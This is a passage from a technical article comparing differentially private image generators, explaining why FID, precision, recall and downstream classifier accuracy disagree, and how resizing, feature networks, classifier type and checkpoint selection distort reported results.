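The drawback is that PE can use the private images only to select among images the public model generates. DP-SGD changes the generator's weights, so a model pretrained on photographs can gradually learn to generate satellite images. PE never changes the weights, and each private image's vote goes to the nearest candidate, even if none looks much like it. Repeated variation can move the candidates a long way from where they started, and the 2023 paper proves that they converge to the private distribution under certain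 modelling assumptions. Eight rounds may not be enough if the candidates start far from that distribution.

### Satellite images with high recall and poor accuracy

On EuroSAT, PE has an FID of 48.1, far better than DP-FETA's 137.0. But the classifier trained on PE's images gets only 36.8% of real satellite images right, compared with 75.0% for DP-FETA. A classifier trained on the real images gets 97.5%.

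| Method on EuroSAT, ε = 10 | FID | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDP-Diffusion | 24.2 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 73.8% |
| DP-LDM (SD) | 29.7 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 73.1% |
| PE | 48.1 | 0.08 | 0.69 | 36.8% |
| DP-LDM | 69.6 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 78.8% |
| DP-FETA | 137.0 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 75.0% |
| DPDM | 168.8 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 72.8% |
| DP-Kernel | 181.6 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 50.2% |

PE's recall of 0.69 is the highest in the table, so most real satellite images have a PE image near them in feature space. DP-FETA's recall is almost zero. Yet PE did not easily beat DP-FETA on classifier accuracy, which suggests that a classifier needs something other than coverage of the real images.

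The benchmark does not test why it lost, so the explanations here are inferred from the published numbers. First, recall seems to matter little on this data set. DP-FETA, DPDM, DP-LDM (SD) and PDP-Diffusion have fairly similar precision, and their recall ranges from 0.03 to 0.61, yet their accuracies all lie between 72.8% and 75.0%. A few typical pictures of each land-use class may be enough to place the boundaries between classes, just as two images were enough in the toy example of a collapsed generator. Recall seems to matter more on CIFAR-10, where DP-FETA has a recall of 0.02 and an accuracy of 43.3%, while PDP-Diffusion, with somewhat lower precision, has a recall of 0.66 and an accuracy of 70.1%. Photographs of dogs or aeroplanes vary much more than satellite images of forest, so missing that variety probably lowers accuracy more. However, PDP-Diffusion was also pretrained on ImageNet,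 so recall may not explain the whole gap.

PE's precision of 0.08 is an obvious suspect. Under the benchmark's fixed-distance rule, only 8% of PE's 60,000 images, or about 4,800, lie close to any real one, and those 4,800 account for all of the recall. The other 55,000 mostly add training examples that look like nothing in EuroSAT. (The recall may also be inflated. Gong and colleagues cite Kynkäänniemi and colleagues for this measure, and if their code uses those researchers' variable spheres, widely scattered synthetic images get large spheres that catch many real images.)

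But low precision can't be the full explanation, since irrelevant images don't necessarily harm a classifier, as in Ravuri and Vinyals' example of a generator that sometimes returns noise. DP-Kernel provides more direct evidence. It scores worse than PE on FID, precision and recall, yet a classifier trained on its images is 13 points more accurate than one trained on PE's. PE's images must lack something that these three measures, all of which ignore labels, don't capture.

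The most likely problem is therefore that the labels don't match the images. A real picture of a forest counts towards recall even if the synthetic image near it is labelled "river". PE tries to keep the classes apart by voting within each class. But if the public model produces few candidates that look like land seen from above, private images of forest and of pasture may vote for the same kind of green texture, which would then appear in the training data under both labels. One could test this by labelling PE's images with a classifier trained on the real EuroSAT data and counting how often its labels differ from PE's.

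The Inception Score supports part of this account. It is high when the Inception network, which was trained only on ImageNet's classes, assigns each image to a class with high confidence and assigns the set as a whole to many classes. PE scores 8.16 on EuroSAT, while PDP-Diffusion and DP-LDM (SD), which both have a better FID, score at most 3.39. PE's images probably still look like varied ImageNet objects and textures, unlike real satellite images. Gong and colleagues draw a similar conclusion on Camelyon, writing that PE's images have high visual quality but do not resemble the private ones. PE has a recall of 0.77, a precision of 0.01 and an accuracy of 64.9% on that dataset.

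PE's good FID may also come partly from how it selects images. According to the Sim-PE paper, the voting uses distances between Inception features. Each round therefore moves the candidates closer to the private images in the same feature space that FID uses, whether or not this helps a classifier that works from pixels. The 2023 paper by Lin and colleagues also reports good results on CIFAR-10 with features from CLIP, a different network, so shared features cannot be the only reason for PE's low FIDs.

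### Faces and the majority-class rate

On CelebA, PE has an FID of 22.0, about half of DP-LDM's 40.4. But PE's classifier is 74.2% accurate and DP-LDM's is 92.4% accurate, so PE's classifier makes more than three times as many mistakes.

The baseline for these accuracies is 61.4% rather than the usual 50% for two classes. Lin and colleagues note in the Sim-PE paper that this is the majority-class rate, which a classifier would score by labeling every face female. GS-WGAN's accuracy of 61.5% therefore means that the classifier learned almost nothing from its images, and DP-NTK's 64.2% is not much better. PE scores 12.8 percentage points above the baseline and DP-LDM scores 31.0 above it, compared with 36.3 for a classifier trained on real faces.

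Judged against the same baseline, a more extreme case occurs at a higher resolution. When Gong and colleagues generated faces at 128 by 128 pixels, PrivImage had the second-best FID of the thirteen, 106.3, but an accuracy of only 61.2%. DP-LDM had an FID of 156.1 and the best accuracy, 83.6%. Anyone choosing between the two by FID alone would have picked PrivImage and ended up with images that were useless for this classification task.

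The face results include a real counterpart to the toy example with shuffled labels. For Sim-PE, Lin and colleagues used 1.2 million faces that other researchers had made with 3D graphics software. Before using any private CelebA images, they drew faces from this collection at random, with labels unrelated to gender. These faces had an FID of 37.2, slightly better than DP-LDM's 40.4 at ε = 10. But a classifier trained on them only matched the majority-class rate, while one trained on DP-LDM's images reached 92.4% accuracy.

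PE's labels are probably better than random but still unreliable. Photographs of men and women share features such as pose, lighting and background, so gender may have only a small effect on which candidate is nearest to a private face. A variation step could also change a face's apparent gender without changing its label. Neither problem would worsen pooled FID much.

### When the public images suit the private data

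If PE's weakness is a poor supply of candidates, a better supply should improve its results. ImageNet is a close match for CIFAR-10, and PE does well there by both scores. The 2023 paper by Lin and colleagues reports an FID of 7.9 at ε = 0.67, which Ghalebikesabi and colleagues' fine-tuned diffusion model reached only at ε = 32. A classifier trained on PE's images was also 6.1 percentage points more accurate than one trained on the diffusion model's images, again at a smaller ε.

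Gong and colleagues tested the effect of the match directly by varying which part of ImageNet the public model was trained on. PE's accuracy was 67.7% with the 5% of categories closest to CIFAR-10, compared with 52.6% for a random 5% and 54.7% for all of ImageNet. Feature Likelihood Divergence, a fidelity measure that also penalises copying, improved too, from 8.5 with all of ImageNet to 4.5 with the matched categories (lower is better). Match was not the only factor, since a random 10% of categories gave 37.9% accuracy, well below the random 5%, for no obvious reason.

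Sim-PE takes its candidates from simulators instead of a public model. For MNIST, Lin and colleagues used a program that renders text. A random image is a character drawn with random settings, and a variation is the same character with slightly altered settings. For CelebA, they used computer-rendered faces. They did not have access to the rendering software, so they worked from the released images and defined a variation of a face as one of its nearest neighbours in the collection. They also tried a generator of cartoon avatars, first alone and then as a source of starting images for the ImageNet model.

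| Data set | Source of candidates | FID, ε = 1 | Accuracy, ε = 1 | FID, ε = 10 | Accuracy, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ImageNet model | 48.8 | 27.9% | 45.3 | 32.7% |
| MNIST | text renderer | 20.7 | 89.1% | 9.4 | 93.6% |
| CelebA | ImageNet model | 23.4 | 70.5% | 22.0 | 74.2% |
| CelebA | rendered faces | 24.7 | 80.0% | 20.8 | 82.5% |
| CelebA | cartoon avatars | 101.4 | 62.6% | 99.5 | 63.2% |
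| CelebA | avatars, then ImageNet model | 15.0 | 72.7% | 11.9 | 78.1% |

On MNIST, both scores improved greatly. The text renderer alone is a poor generator, with an FID of 86.2 and an accuracy of 11.6%, because its random digits have the wrong sizes and labels. The votes of the private digits fixed most of these errors, because the renderer can draw every digit in roughly the right style and so good candidates were available.

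The two scores diverged again on CelebA, where rendered faces raised PE's accuracy by 8 to 10 points but hardly changed its FID. Lin and colleagues note that the rendered faces fill more of the frame than the real ones, and that selecting from a fixed collection can't correct this. Such a difference would raise FID without making men and women harder to tell apart.

Starting with avatars and finishing with the ImageNet model improved both scores over the ImageNet model alone. At both privacy budgets, this combination had a much better FID than the rendered faces but a lower accuracy. The two scores therefore disagree even when PE is the selection method in both cases and only the candidates differ.

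Neither source brought PE close to the best trained generators on CelebA, which reach about 94% at ε = 10. PE also trails on Camelyon, where Ghalebikesabi and colleagues' trained model reached 91.1% at the same ε. The 2023 paper reports 80.3% for PE at ε = 10, well above the benchmark's 64.9%, but it used five times as many generated images and a different set-up. Lin and colleagues accept that training is still the more promising approach when no suitable public model exists and there are enough private images.

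Newer methods mostly follow that advice and look for more efficient ways to adapt a generator to the private images. Gong's doctoral thesis, *Towards High Quality DP Image Synthesis* (2026), presents two. FETA-Pro extends DP-FETA by warming up the generator on noisy summaries of the private images before DP-SGD begins. DP-SAPF starts from a public diffusion model, privately selects the parameter matrices that matter most for the new data, and fine-tunes small additions to only those matrices. Both methods change the generator's weights, so unlike PE they can learn to produce images that the public model would rarely produce.

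## MNIST digits whose FID depends on image size

On MNIST, DP-LDM and DP-LoRA combine a poor FID with an accurate classifier, the reverse of what Private Evolution often did. At ε = 10, their FIDs are 99.1 and 95.4, among the worst of the thirteen generators, yet classifiers trained on their images get 95.5% and 97.1% of real digits right. Most of this disagreement seems to come from how the images were measured. The two FIDs fell to 13.4 and 12.1 when Gong and colleagues handled the images at 32 by 32 pixels instead of MNIST's original 28 by 28.

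Those lower FIDs would move DP-LoRA from eleventh place to fifth and DP-LDM from twelfth to sixth. They would also raise the rank correlation between FID and accuracy on MNIST from 0.65 to 0.93. The calculation is rough because the other eleven FIDs are still for 28-by-28 images.

### Two explanations for the gap

Gong and colleagues suggest that the images keep what a classifier needs, such as the shapes of the digits, but may lack realistic textures, colours and fine details. They also point out that the original code for DP-LDM and DP-LoRA resizes MNIST to 32 by 32, and that their own FIDs at that size are similar to the published ones.

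Resizing accounts for far more of the gap than missing texture does. It removes 85.7 of DP-LDM's 99.1 FID points and 83.3 of DP-LoRA's 95.4, or about 87% of each. Missing texture could explain at most the 12 or 13 points that remain, and probably fewer, since even the best generator in the benchmark has an FID of 2.3. MNIST digits also have no colour and very little texture to lose.

The texture explanation is more convincing for photographs. DP-LDM's image compression could lose detail that DP-LDM (SD), the pixel version, keeps. CIFAR-10 images are already 32 by 32, so they need no resizing, and DP-LDM's FID on them is 47.4, against 19.8 for the pixel version. On MNIST, DP-LDM's FID at 32 by 32 is 13.4, lower than the pixel version's 18.7, so there is no sign that compression did any harm. Fashion-MNIST images are also 28 by 28, so resizing may account for part of DP-LDM's FID of 53.2 on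 them too, but Gong and colleagues give no 32-by-32 result for that data set.

They don't explain why a four-pixel difference matters so much. The most likely reason is that DP-LDM and DP-LoRA generate 32-by-32 images, which the benchmark then shrinks to match the real digits. The published settings for their denoiser list attention layers at sizes 16, 8 and 4. These seem to fit a 32-pixel image halved repeatedly, whereas 28 halves to 14 and 7. Shrinking would soften the edges of the synthetic digits and leave the real ones sharp. At 32 by 32, the real digits are resized instead, and a generator trained on resized digits would reproduce their softness.

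We can test the effect of resizing without a generator by enlarging the real digits to 32 by 32, shrinking them back to 28 by 28, and computing their FID to the untouched originals. A value near 80 would mean that resizing alone could produce the gap. A value near 0 would point to a real difference between the generated images at the two sizes, perhaps because Gong and colleagues retrained the models at 32 by 32. They don't report whether they did.

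### From a small grey digit to Inception features

The Inception network expects colour photographs of 299 by 299 pixels. *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling* (2026), a study of image generators without privacy noise, describes a standard way to convert MNIST digits:

1. Copy the grey image into the red, green and blue channels.
2. Enlarge it to 299 by 299 by bilinear interpolation, which makes each new pixel a weighted average of the nearest old ones.
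3. Rescale the pixel values to lie between −1 and 1, and run the network.

Enlarging a 28-by-28 digit and converting it to colour turns 784 numbers into 268,203. Each original pixel becomes a smooth patch nearly 11 pixels wide, so most of the network's input is interpolated. The softness of the edges depends on the image's size before enlargement and on any earlier resizing.

A person would hardly notice such differences, but they can affect the features Inception extracts. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi et al., 2022) notes that ImageNet classifiers are known to rely mainly on texture rather than shape. A classifier trained on synthetic digits can instead learn the shape of a 7 from slightly blurred images and still recognise a sharp one, which would explain how DP-LoRA's images produced a 97.1% accurate classifier.

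The 2026 study converts both real and generated digits to 32 by 32 pixels before enlarging them, so that the conversion affects both sets in the same way.

### ImageNet classes and the meaning of a low FID

The Inception features are unsuitable for digits even when both sets of images are treated the same way. A single linear layer turns the 2,048 features into the network's scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the features carry almost the same information as the scores. No ImageNet class is a handwritten digit, so a digit can only activate features that help to recognise other things. FID then measures how well the synthetic digits reproduce the real digits' accidental resemblance to those things.

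Kynkäänniemi and colleagues studied this problem on faces, which also have no ImageNet class. They took 49,999 generated faces, added one more, and calculated which parts of the added image most influenced FID. These parts were mostly outside the face, on objects such as seat belts and bow ties that have ImageNet classes.

They then tested whether matching ImageNet classes could lower FID without improving the images. In the simplest version, they recorded Inception's top class for each of 50,000 real images and chose generated images with the same mix of top classes. FID fell by 8% to 11% across five collections of photographs.

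A stronger version selected images by their features, without changing the generator. For most of the collections, the researchers generated 250,000 candidates, gave each one a weight, and adjusted the weights to minimise FID. They then drew 50,000 images at random according to these weights. To check whether the selected images were better, they also computed the Fréchet distance with features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions.

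| Photographs | FID before | FID after | CLIP distance before | CLIP distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 5.30 | 1.78 | 2.76 | 2.64 |
| Cats | 8.25 | 3.05 | 8.94 | 7.98 |
| Cars | 5.65 | 2.11 | 7.75 | 7.33 |
| Places | 12.96 | 3.59 | 16.35 | 14.54 |
| Dogs | 10.25 | 5.92 | 4.25 | 4.04 |

FID fell by 42% to 72%, but the CLIP distance fell by only 4% to 11%. The selected images did not look obviously better, and those with the largest weights had visible flaws about as often as those with the smallest weights.

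This experiment shows how far FID can be lowered on purpose, but not how wrong it usually is. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also found a case where FID was misleading without anyone trying to lower it. Projected FastGAN, a face generator trained with help from an ImageNet classifier, had about the same FID as StyleGAN2 but produced many more distorted faces. The CLIP distance correctly rated StyleGAN2 as better.

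The same effect could favour the private generators pretrained on ImageNet and Private Evolution, which also selects images by their Inception features. But the advantage can't be large in every case, because on MNIST DP-FETA has an FID of 3.4 without using public images, slightly better than PDP-Diffusion's 3.8 with ImageNet pretraining.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still consider FID dependable for spotting failed training runs and following a single model's progress. Improvements in FID from tuning one model's settings also generally seem to be real. The researchers trust FID less for comparing models that differ substantially in architecture or training, as most of the methods in the private benchmark do.

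### Why fewer images give a higher FID

FID also depends on how many images go into it. Suppose a perfect generator draws N images from exactly the same distribution as N real ones. Each sample mean misses the true mean by a random error, and the expected squared distance between the two sample means is

2 Tr(Σ) / N,

where Σ is the true covariance matrix of the features. A squared distance can't be negative, so these errors push FID up instead of averaging out. Errors in the two covariance matrices raise it further.

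Kynkäänniemi and colleagues measured the effect with one fixed StyleGAN2 generator for each of two collections:

| Real + generated images | FID, faces | FID, cats |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 + 5,000 | 11.65 | 17.38 |
| 10,000 + 10,000 | 8.31 | 12.42 |
| 50,000 + 50,000 | 5.30 | 8.25 |

Using 5,000 images instead of 50,000 more than doubled both FIDs. Repeating the measurement would not have revealed this bias, because the standard deviation over ten repeats was only 0.04 for faces at either sample size. The FID for faces is roughly a + c/N, where N is the number of images and a is about 4.5, so even 50,000 images leave an upward bias of nearly one point. The bias was larger for cats than for faces, so no single correction works for every data set.

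Sample size cannot explain the MNIST case, since Gong and colleagues generated 60,000 images for every method. It matters more for small private collections. EuroSAT contains only 27,000 real images, so the estimate of the real covariance is noisier, no matter how many synthetic images a generator produces. The bias would be much larger for a hospital with only a few thousand scans.

### Resizing code and network versions

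The same images and the same formula can give different FIDs if the images are resized differently. In *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021) resized faces from 1,024 pixels to Inception's 299 with several common functions. When an image shrinks, each new pixel should average over a wide enough area of the old image. The PIL library does this, but the PyTorch function they tested uses a fixed, narrow area, which leaves jagged artefacts.

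| Resizing function | Real faces against the same faces resized with PIL bicubic | Generated faces against real faces resized with PIL bicubic | Generated against real, both resized with this function |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIL bicubic | 0 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| PIL bilinear | 0.64 | 4.03 | 2.99 |
| PyTorch bilinear | 4.36 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| Nearest pixel | 7.43 | 10.67 | 2.68 |

Two copies of the same real faces, resized with different code, had an FID of 4.36, which is higher than the generator's FID of 2.98. Resizing both sets with the same function nearly removed the effect on these faces. But on MetFaces, another collection of faces, switching both sets from PIL bicubic to PyTorch bilinear still lowered FID from 65.3 to 57.5.

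These exact numbers don't apply to MNIST, because digits must be enlarged to fit Inception's input, which doesn't create the same artefacts. But treating real and synthetic images differently can still distort FID, and this is the most likely explanation for DP-LDM's FID of 99.1.

File formats can cause a similar mismatch. Parmar and colleagues saved real 256-pixel faces as JPEG files at the common quality setting of 75 and measured an FID of about 21 between them and the uncompressed originals. The effect was stronger for smaller images, which is a reason to avoid JPEG for 32-pixel data. But compressing the output of a generator trained on JPEG photographs of churches improved its FID from 4.00 to 3.48, because the compression added artefacts that the real photographs also had.

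FID also depends on the weights of the Inception network. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues scored the same face generator at 5.30 with the official TensorFlow network and at 3.69 with PyTorch's own version. For cats, the scores were 8.25 and 6.64. The difference comes from the weights, not the programming framework. Gong and colleagues work in PyTorch, but they use weights from the pytorch-fid package. The name of that weights file includes the same date as the official TensorFlow network, so it is probably a converted copy.

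### Other features and other distances

The most direct fix for MNIST is to take features from a network trained on digits. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025), which studies repeated training on synthetic data without privacy noise, trains a small convolutional network to classify MNIST and computes the Fréchet distance on features from its second-to-last layer. The conclusions were the same as with ordinary FID. This is reassuring for comparisons within one family of models, but it doesn't test a case like DP-LDM, where the image size changes.

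Digit features remove the dependence on ImageNet classes and may also be less sensitive to slight blur, but the sample-size bias and the Gaussian approximation remain. The score becomes less independent of downstream accuracy, because a network trained to tell digits apart can ignore anything that doesn't help with that. Every research group would also need to use the same network. This is difficult for truly private images, because publishing a network trained on them would require its own privacy guarantee.

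Scores on different scales can also cause confusion when they are all called FID. *PEARL* (Liew, Takahashi and Ueno, 2021) presents a private generator that adds noise once to a summary of the data and then trains on that summary as often as needed. It reports an FID of 3.52 on MNIST at ε = 1, while the diffusion model from Dockhorn and colleagues, with its sampler tuned for FID, reached 23.4 at the same ε. A score as low as 3.52 would make sense if the features came from a small digit classifier such as LeNet instead of Inception, but the main text of *PEARL* doesn't name the network and leaves the definition of FID to an appendix.

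CLIP is a more general alternative. It was not trained on ImageNet labels, and the false improvement in the resampling experiment had little effect on the CLIP distance. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also describe a case in which the images visibly improved and the CLIP distance fell by about 40%. DINOv2 learns from images without any labels, so it should also avoid relying on the ImageNet classes. Everyone can share either network without touching private data. But both still need resized images, and neither was designed for isolated grey digits, so a low distance on MNIST would need checking.

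Kernel distances change the formula instead of the features. The usual one, Kernel Inception Distance (KID), compares pairs of images with a function k and estimates

E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where x and x′ are the features of two different real images, y and y′ are those of two different synthetic images, and k(x, y) = (x·y/2048 + 1)³. Leaving out comparisons of an image with itself makes the estimate unbiased, so its average does not depend on the number of images, though small samples still make it noisy. KID also needs no Gaussian approximation, and it is sensitive to differences in the third moments of the features as well as in their means and covariances.

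Using KID instead of FID doesn't fix the problem with the features. In the resampling experiment, KID fell by 87% to 96%, even more than FID. A version of KID whose kernel is sensitive to all moments fell just as far. KID doesn't fix mismatched resizing either. In Parmar and colleagues' test, the same real faces resized with PyTorch and with PIL had a KID of 0.0043, more than eight times the generator's KID of 0.0005.

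The choice of distance can change which private method looks better. In the MNIST results from Liew and colleagues, DP-CGAN, a private GAN, beats DP-MERF by FID (17.3 against 49.9) but loses by KID (0.286 against 0.148). A kernel distance on CLIP or DINOv2 features would address FID's reliance on ImageNet classes, its sample-size bias and its Gaussian approximation, but it might not predict downstream accuracy any better.

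### When FIDs from two papers are comparable

FIDs from two private-synthesis papers are comparable only if the papers match in four respects:

- the real images, including the split and the size in pixels;
- every resizing and compression step, for both the real and the synthetic images;
- the weights of the Inception network;
- the numbers of real and synthetic images.

Generating the same number of images does not make two papers' FIDs comparable. Gong and colleagues' benchmark and Liew and colleagues' *PEARL* both generate 60,000 images and test DP-MERF on MNIST. The benchmark reports an FID of 106.3 at ε = 10, while *PEARL* reports 49.9 at ε = 1, less than half as high under much stricter privacy. On Fashion-MNIST, the FIDs are 106.4 and 37.0, respectively. Differences in implementation may contribute to the gap, but the two papers' FIDs should not be ranked together unless someone recomputes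 them.

Dockhorn and colleagues reported FIDs of 5.01 on MNIST and 18.6 on Fashion-MNIST at ε = 10 for their diffusion model, and the benchmark gives 4.4 and 17.1 for the same method. The two FID scales therefore seem close, even though Gong and colleagues changed some of the training settings. But the benchmark's 28-by-28 FIDs for DP-LDM and DP-LoRA are about 80 points above those in the original papers, so agreement on one method does not guarantee it for others.

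Smaller differences in FID need a stricter check. Changing the Inception weights moved FID by 1.6 points on both faces and cats. A shift of that size would not affect a comparison between PrivImage's 2.3 on MNIST and DP-GAN's 30.3, but it could easily reverse the order of PrivImage, DP-FETA, PDP-Diffusion and DPDM, whose FIDs all lie between 2.3 and 4.4. For differences that small, it is safest to obtain the synthetic images and score them all with the same code.

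## How the classifier is trained and chosen

FID can change when only the measuring code changes. Downstream accuracy can likewise change when the generator stays the same, because it depends on how many synthetic images the classifier trains on, what kind of network it is, and how the evaluator decides which version of it to test. For example, the CIFAR-10 generator from Ghalebikesabi and colleagues has an FID of 9.8 at ε = 10, but classifiers trained on its images range in accuracy from 72.9% to 88.0%.

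### One generator, four accuracies

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues used an ImageNet-pretrained diffusion model with 80 million parameters as the generator. They first trained a wide residual network, a standard image classifier, on 50,000 synthetic images, the same number as in the real training set. They then changed how they trained the classifier but kept the same generator.

| Classifier | Accuracy on real CIFAR-10 images |
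|---|---|
| One network, 50,000 synthetic images | 72.9% |
| One network, 1 million synthetic images | 86.0% |
| One network pretrained on ImageNet, 50,000 synthetic images | 86.6% |
| Five networks combined | 88.0% |

The error rate fell from 27.1% to 12.0%, so the best classifier made fewer than half as many mistakes as the first. (The paper is unclear about how many images the five networks used. Its summary table describes a synthetic set of the original size, but the text points to a chart of larger sets.)

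None of these steps weakens the privacy guarantee. The million images come from a finished generator, so generating them is post-processing, as it was for the first 50,000. ImageNet is public. The five networks were all trained on synthetic data and differ only in the random batches used to train them. The guarantee would weaken only if someone used private images to choose among the resulting classifiers.

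FID can't measure these improvements because it compares synthetic images with real ones without using a CIFAR-10 classifier. Pretraining or combining classifiers doesn't change the images. Generating a million images instead of 50,000 changes the sample but not the distribution it comes from, so it would only slightly reduce FID's upward bias.

A larger synthetic set helps a classifier by showing it more of the variety the generator has learned, so the classifier relies less on the quirks of particular images. The benefit depends on how much variety there is. On MNIST, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues found virtually no gain from more images. Dockhorn and colleagues found no significant improvement from using more than 60,000 images on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and suggest that 60,000 already represent what their model learned. *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training*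 (2026) reports no benefit from a synthetic set larger than the real one.

Pretraining seems to make up for a small synthetic set. With a classifier pretrained on ImageNet, training on more than 50,000 synthetic images brought no significant improvement. The classifier could probably already recognise fur, wheels and wings, and needed the synthetic images mainly to learn the ten CIFAR-10 classes. But its accuracy is then a weaker measure of the generator, because it partly reflects the ImageNet pretraining.

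### Comparing accuracies from different papers

The 15-point range from this one generator is wider than the range across the six best generators in the benchmark by Gong and colleagues, whose CIFAR-10 accuracies run from 64.8% to 78.4%. A paper with a mediocre generator and a carefully trained classifier could therefore report a higher accuracy than a paper with a better generator.

As their headline result, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues report raising the best CIFAR-10 accuracy from 51.0% to 88.0%, but only part of this 37-point gain came from better images. Their first classifier, with no extra images or pretraining, accounts for 21.9 points, and the other 15.1 came from better use of the same generator. Even the 21.9 points may not all be due to the images, because the earlier method's classifier may have been different.

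Most researchers now avoid part of this problem by generating a fixed number of images. Dockhorn and colleagues used 60,000 to match earlier work, as did *From Easy to Hard* (2025), which introduced DP-FETA. *DP-SAPF* (2026) follows the same convention and adopts Gong and colleagues' evaluation framework. *TraceDiffusion* (2026) applies a stricter rule to chest X-rays and faces. For each yes-or-no label, every source, including the real data, supplies the same number of positive and negative training images. The paper also fixes the classifier, data splits and training settings in advance.

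Training classifiers on equal numbers of synthetic images makes a comparison between generators fair, but it can hide differences that matter in use. More images will add little to accuracy if a generator repeats a few images, but may keep improving it if the output is more varied. Two such generators could give the same accuracy at 60,000 images and very different accuracy at a million. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues argue that evaluations should reflect how people will use a generator, and someone building a product would generate as many images as helped. Reporting accuracy at two or three sizes would keep the comparison fair and show whether more images help. This would take more computing time but cause no further privacy loss.

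### The type of classifier can reverse a ranking

Dockhorn and colleagues tested their diffusion model, DPDM, with three types of classifier. Logistic regression scores each class with a weighted sum of the pixels. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds layers between the pixels and the class scores, but its structure doesn't encode which pixels are neighbours. A CNN detects local patterns wherever they occur in the image.

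They also trained PEARL, the generator from Liew and colleagues, and scored it the same way. The table gives the results on Fashion-MNIST at ε = 1, with DPDM's two samplers listed separately.

| Generator | FID | Logistic regression | MLP | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPDM, tuned for FID | 37.8 | 71.5% | 71.7% | 73.6% |
| DPDM, tuned for accuracy | 51.4 | 76.3% | 76.9% | 79.4% |
| PEARL | 109 | 74.4% | 74.0% | 68.3% |

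The FID-tuned DPDM has a far better FID than PEARL, but whether accuracy ranks them the same way depends on the classifier. PEARL's accuracy is 2.9 points higher than DPDM's with logistic regression and 5.3 points lower with a CNN.

A CNN trained on PEARL's images was also less accurate than a logistic regression model trained on them, although CNNs are normally the better image classifiers. A likely reason, which Dockhorn and colleagues do not test, is that PEARL gets the overall shape of a shirt or a shoe roughly right but adds false local detail. Logistic regression depends mostly on the overall shape, while a CNN also learns the false detail, which real photographs lack.

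The reversal is not common. Of the six combinations of data set and privacy budget in this experiment, Fashion-MNIST at ε = 1 is the only one where the winner between PEARL and the FID-tuned DPDM depends on the classifier. (Dockhorn and colleagues also confirm that PEARL's very low published FIDs use LeNet features. With Inception features, they measured 121 instead of 3.52 on MNIST at ε = 1.)

The choice of classifier also reverses the ranking of two samplers for the same DPDM weights, though by a smaller margin. At ε = 0.2, on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, deterministic DDIM scores higher than the Churn sampler with logistic regression and the MLP, but lower with the CNN. The differences are at most 1.5 points. Churn's advantage with the CNN is not surprising, because Dockhorn and colleagues chose its settings for the highest CNN accuracy.

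A weak classifier can also hide differences between generators because it limits how high any of them can score. Gong and colleagues note that the best classifier in one earlier study reached only 87.9% accuracy on real Fashion-MNIST images, compared with 94.4% for a modern network. Their benchmark uses three modern designs (ResNet, WideResNet and ResNeXt).

### Whether synthetic data can choose the classifier

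Someone who receives only synthetic images has to choose a classifier without seeing any real images. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues tested how well this works on CIFAR-10. They trained three network designs, each with several learning rates and strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Their published settings give 33 combinations.

In the first test, they trained every classifier on synthetic images and compared its accuracy on synthetic test images with its accuracy on real ones. This matches the case where an outside team trains and releases the classifier. In the second test, they trained each combination twice, once on 50,000 synthetic images and once on 50,000 real ones, and tested each version on the same kind of data it was trained on. This matches the case where the outside team only recommends a design and the owner of the private data trains the final model.

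In both tests, selecting with synthetic data led to the best or second-best combination, and the overall rankings were similar. But the classifiers overfitted to the synthetic images, and the best settings for a single design were not obvious. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues therefore recommend using synthetic data for broad choices rather than fine ones.

During training, an evaluator saves many versions of the classifier, called checkpoints. Deciding when to stop training means choosing among these checkpoints, which often differ by only a few points of accuracy. A classifier that trains for too long on imperfect synthetic images can keep getting better at recognising them while getting worse at recognising real ones.

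### Four ways to choose a checkpoint

Gong and colleagues examined how earlier researchers chose the checkpoint to report. They found code for ten of the twelve methods. For five of those ten, the researchers had chosen the checkpoint by its accuracy on the private test set, the same images used to compute the final score.

| Protocol | How it chooses the checkpoint | Who uses it | Main weakness |
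|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed epoch | Stops after a set number of passes through the data | DP-MERF, DP-NTK, DP-Kernel | May stop too early or too late |
| Private test set | Highest accuracy on the images used for the final score | PE, GS-WGAN, DP-LoRA, DP-FETA, PrivImage | Inflates the score and breaks differential privacy |
| Synthetic validation | Highest accuracy on synthetic images kept out of training | DPDM, DP-LDM | May choose a checkpoint that does badly on real images |
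| Noisy private validation | Highest noisy score on separate private images | Gong and colleagues' benchmark, Sim-PE | Leaves fewer private images for training the generator |

A paper's text does not always make clear which protocol it used. *From Easy to Hard* says its accuracy test follows DPDM, which held back 10% of the synthetic images for validation, but Gong and colleagues list the code for *From Easy to Hard* among the implementations that use the private test set.

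Choosing a checkpoint by its test accuracy inflates the reported score because the highest of many measurements is partly due to luck. Suppose an evaluator has 150 checkpoints, each with a true accuracy of 50% on satellite images. On EuroSAT's 4,000 test images, each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 0.8 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 150 would score about 52%. Real checkpoints share many mistakes, so the actual inflation should be smaller, and scoring the chosen checkpoint on fresh test images would remove it.

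Choosing a checkpoint by its accuracy on the private test set also breaches privacy, which is a separate problem from the bias. Suppose two checkpoints are tied on that set, and the rule for ties selects the first. If one photograph is added that only the second classifies correctly, the second is selected instead. The probability of releasing the second checkpoint rises from 0 to 1, which no finite ε allows unless δ is 1. *Duet* (2019), which presents a programming language for checking privacy guarantees, also warns about choosing models by their accuracy on sensitive test data.

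This breach affects the chosen classifier and any published result that depends on the choice. The synthetic images keep their privacy guarantee because they were finished before anyone trained a classifier. For public benchmarks such as MNIST, the harm is only theoretical, but a hospital that released a classifier chosen this way could not claim the stated ε for it.

### Noisy private validation, step by step

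Gong and colleagues' solution is to choose the checkpoint on separate private images and add noise to the comparison:

1. Split the private images into training, validation and test sets. For EuroSAT, these contain 21,000, 2,000 and 4,000 images.
2. Train the generator on the training set with privacy budget ε.
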